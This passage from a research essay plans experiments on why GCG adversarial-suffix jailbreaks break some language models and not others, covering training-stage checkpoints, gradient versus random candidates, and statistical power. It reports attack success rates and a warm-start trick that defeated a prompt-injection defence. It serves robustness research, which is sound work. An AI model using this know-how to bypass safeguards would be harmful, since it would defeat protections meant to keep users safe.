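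Training many small models is practical. To compare ways of limiting the weights, Newhouse and colleagues trained 800 transformers with about two million parameters each. Models of that size can't hold a conversation, so they suit only tests in which the attack forces a harmless output. Tests of refusal need larger models, but perhaps not very large ones.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave safety training to models with as few as 150 million parameters. Their main experiment used 150 models with one billion parameters each. They took three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text and gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each model and sampled 20 answers to each prompt.

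Two models from the same pretraining run broke on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For models from separate runs on the same text, the correlation was 0.811, hardly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different text. The choice of text accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models broke. The rest came from chance differences between pretraining runs (32%) and in the order of the safety training (19%).

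With only one model per design, a chance difference could therefore look like an effect of width or vocabulary. In Chang and colleagues' data, a single model's success rate estimated the rate for its training text with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Two designs with one model each would have to differ by more than about 9.5 points for the difference to be significant. With three pretraining runs per design, 5.5 points would be enough. These figures come from fixed text prompts, and chance may matter more or less for GCG.

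Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their safety-trained models, so anyone could run GCG on them. Those trained on the same text have the same width, vocabulary and architecture, and differ only because of randomness in training. If GCG's success varied as much among them as it does among ordinary chat models, differences in those features would not be needed to explain large gaps.

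For harmless targets, researchers can also use Pythia. Every size has 154 public checkpoints, and all sizes share the same tokenizer and order of training data (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026). *PolyPythias* (2025) adds runs with different seeds, starting at 14 million parameters. Some of these models are faulty. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) excludes two of the nine 410-million-parameter runs because their training loss spiked, and one checkpoint of the 1B model because of abnormal weights.

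### Attacking one model at successive stages of training

The best test of whether refusal explains the differences follows one model through pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training and adversarial training. At each stage, researchers would attack the model with two kinds of target: a harmful request from a public benchmark, and a harmless sentence unrelated to the user's question, such as "The blue kettle is on the shelf" in reply to a request for a poem. Forcing the model to produce the harmless sentence measures how easily an attacker can control it when there is nothing to refuse.

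Researchers should keep the suffix length, search method and budget the same at every training stage. The target's starting probability will change with training, so they should choose harmless target sentences with similar starting losses at each stage. They also need to control for the chat template, which the pretrained model wasn't trained on. They could attack the model at every stage with plain text, then repeat the attacks with the template at the later stages.

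Let $C$ be the median computation that an attack needs to succeed. The effect specific to harmful requests is

$$R = \frac{C_{\text{harmful, after}} \,/\, C_{\text{harmful, before}}}{C_{\text{harmless, after}} \,/\, C_{\text{harmless, before}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after safety training an attacker needs 100 times as much effort to get harmful requests answered and four times as much to get the harmless sentence. Then $R$ is 25, and the factor of four reflects the model becoming harder for an attacker to control in general. The comparison should start from the instruction-tuned model, because a pretrained model may answer harmful requests without any attack.

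If $R$ is close to 1, refusal structure doesn't explain the added resistance. If $R$ is large and the harmless sentence is as easy to force as before, neither token geometry nor a general change in slope or curvature explains the added resistance. Safety training might still have flattened the loss only for harmful answers, so researchers should measure the slope for both the harmful answer and the harmless sentence.

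Suitable models already exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses three series of open models, each with a pretrained version and versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Two are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, and the third is OLMo 2. Results that hold in all three would not depend on one recipe or one base model. Researchers could see more precisely when resistance appears by testing the seven released checkpoints of OLMo2-7B-Instruct listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). They would have to add the adversarial training themselves, but Fu and Wang's version took only sixty updates.

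Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) ran part of this test in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*. They attacked checkpoints saved while models were being trained to resist prompt injection, trying to make each model write one harmless word. On the final Llama-3-8B trained with a defence called SecAlign, standard GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 prompts, and running it for many more steps barely helped. A search that started from suffixes found on earlier checkpoints had a success rate of up to 96% on models with this defence. Models may therefore seem to become more resistant during training because the attack starts its search in the wrong place.

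The attack's harmless target word doesn't separate refusal from controllability, though, because the attack planted an instruction to write the word, and the models had been trained to ignore planted instructions. The proposed test should use a target unrelated to anything the model has learned to resist.

### Comparing exact, predicted and random candidates

If curvature makes the gradient a poor guide for GCG on resistant models, a shortlist of tokens chosen by gradient should be little better on those models than a random shortlist. Ciosek and colleagues compared exact and predicted gradients, but they used random suffixes without any search, so their comparison can't settle this.

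The missing experiment runs GCG three times on each request, making the shortlist once from the exact gradient, once from a predicted gradient and once from random draws. All three runs use the same starting suffix, permitted tokens, target, batch size, rule for accepting a swap and number of loss checks, which take most of the computation. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) explains that making the shortlist takes one forward and one backward pass, while checking $B$ candidates takes $B$ forward passes. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the gradient adds only about 0.6% to the computation needed to check 512 candidates. With 32 candidates it adds about 9%, so experiments with small batches should also report total computation.

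Batch size also affects the result. Suppose one in 1,000 random swaps lowers the loss, compared with five in 1,000 swaps chosen using the gradient. A batch of 512 candidates then has a 40% chance of containing at least one improvement if the swaps are random and a 92% chance if they are chosen using the gradient. With 4,096 candidates, the chances are 98% and almost 100%. A very large batch would therefore hide a fivefold difference in candidate quality, at least if the experiment measures only whether any swap lowers the loss.

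The experiment should measure how many loss checks each version needs to reach a given success rate. Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B are good models to start with, because GCG succeeds far more often on Qwen2.5-3B. If exact gradients save the same proportion of checks on both, misleading curvature can't explain the gap between them. If exact gradients beat random candidates on Qwen2.5-3B but not on Qwen3-4B, the curvature explanation becomes much more plausible. If all three versions fail on Qwen3-4B even with a very large budget, the shortlist isn't the problem, and there may be few short suffixes that work.

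The tests by Geisler and colleagues and by Hofer and colleagues hint that gradients help more on Llama 3 than on Qwen3-4B, but the two groups used different tasks and objectives.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) examined candidate tokens in a harmless task, finding prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B. Among 64 candidates drawn from the 1,024 tokens ranked highest by the gradient, the higher-ranked ones improved the prompt barely more often than the rest. However, the largest improvements came disproportionately from the highest ranks. Counting improvements without measuring their size could therefore wrongly suggest that the gradient is useless.

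The starting suffix also affects the search's results. Cardoso and colleagues found that starting suffixes written by the model did better than random ones in 62% of comparisons. Even repeated runs from the same suffix varied widely, with a median spread equal to 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Experiments should therefore run each version of the search several times from each of several shared starting suffixes.

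Researchers could also vary the accuracy of the gradient gradually. Ciosek and colleagues did this for a one-step vector attack by mixing predicted and exact gradients. On Llama 2, a mixture with one tenth exact gradient succeeded on three of 50 JailbreakBench requests, the same number as the exact gradient alone, while the predicted gradient alone never succeeded. These numbers are small, but applying the same method to GCG would show how accurate the gradient must be for the search to work on each model.

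Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolbox has the software for the basic test. It includes a GCG-type search that replaces the gradient with random numbers, and it can limit all methods to the same amount of computation. Random candidates should be real tokens rather than random moves in the vector space, because rounding such a move to the nearest token often returns the original token (*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, 2024).

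### Relating smoothness to attack cost across many models

None of these experiments shows whether smoothness explains differences among chat models in general. To find out, researchers would have to measure many models and compare the results with the computation needed to break each one. They should measure slope times token spacing, the curvature ratio $\kappa s/2g$, token spacing relative to vector length, and the two swap measures from the rescaling test. They should test every model on the same requests, with prompts of similar length.

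The outcome for each model is the median amount of computation an attack needs to succeed. A failed run counts as needing more than the budget, so if over half of a model's runs fail, its median is also counted as above the budget. Researchers can still rank the models in that case and use a rank correlation.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical compute figures for Llama-3.1-8B. One GCG step takes about $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ floating-point operations, so 500 steps take $1.7 \times 10^{17}$. Sampling a 256-token answer takes only $3.8 \times 10^{12}$, so an attacker could sample about 87 answers with the compute needed for one step. Experiments that compare models must therefore use the same number of samples for each.

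Dividing the total attack computation by the computation needed for one forward pass corrects for model size. Howe and colleagues instead divided it by the computation used for pretraining, and measured how quickly attack success rises as that fraction grows. A conclusion about smoothness should hold with either correction.

Slope doesn't explain the general pattern if bounded attacks succeed at no larger a radius on models with small normalised slopes. If the gradient predicts the effects of token swaps equally well on resistant and vulnerable models, curvature doesn't explain GCG's failures. A positive correlation between smoothness and resistance would be weaker evidence, because safety training could change both smoothness and refusal. Comparing the matched models and checkpoints is a better way to test causes.

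### How many prompts and models are enough?

For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 percentage points with 100 prompts and ±5.5 with 320. Ciosek and colleagues' intervals, calculated by resampling the prompts, are about the same size. For a difference between two models tested on separate prompts, the margins grow to ±14 and ±8 points. Using the same prompts for both models usually makes the comparison more precise, because some requests are hard for every model.

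The formula fails near zero, where it gives a margin of nothing if no attack succeeds. Yang and colleagues used the Wilson interval instead. For zero successes, its upper end is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

Zero successes in 50 attempts are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, and zero in 100 with up to 4%.

More prompts can't make up for too few models. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation across $N$ models must satisfy

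$$|r| > \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + N - 2}}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of Student's distribution with $N-2$ degrees of freedom (2.10 for 20 models).

| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

With three models, as in several of the studies so far, only an almost perfect correlation would be statistically significant. With 20, a researcher would still miss a true correlation of 0.44 about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 as reliably requires about 85. If researchers test three measures on 20 models, a simple correction for multiple tests raises the correlation needed for significance to about 0.53.

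Measurement noise also weakens correlations. If repeated measurements of slope correlate at 0.8 and repeated measurements of attack cost at 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7} = 0.45$, which is barely significant with 20 models. Researchers can estimate the noise and correct for it by repeating the attacks with new seeds, as Chang and colleagues did.

### Shared ancestry and attack tuning

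The calculations assume that the models are independent, but many chat models descend from the same few pretrained ones. Suppose that 20 models come from five families of four, and that both slope and attack cost correlate at 0.9 within families. The 20 models then carry about as much information as

$$\frac{20}{1 + 3 \times 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 6$$

independent ones, and the smallest significant correlation rises from 0.44 to about 0.81. Treating all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model as separate models would be a worse mistake of the same kind.

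One solution is to compare changes within a family of models descended from the same pretrained model. If a small slope protects against attacks, the models whose slope fell most should have become hardest to attack. This comparison also keeps the tokenizer and most of the architecture fixed. A relationship that appears only between families could come from anything their developers did differently.

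Attack tuning can create a false correlation between small slopes and robustness, even among unrelated models. If a model's embeddings are large and widely spaced, a step of fixed size covers less of the distance between tokens, so the attack progresses slowly. Such a model also tends to have a small raw slope. The small slope will then seem to protect the model, although both results come from the scale of its embedding table. Setting the radius and step size in units of token spacing removes this error.

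The attack still needs tuning for each model. Researchers should try the same number of settings on every model, using requests that aren't in the final test, and report results for both the default and the tuned attack. If tuning closes most of the gaps between models, poorly fitted attack settings caused much of the difference that the other experiments set out to explain. Researchers should also check the attack code. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), an open toolbox, corrects errors in token filtering, chat templates and batched generation, and these corrections alone raised attack success by up to 28%. An error of that size on only some of the models could easily hide a real correlation or produce a false one.
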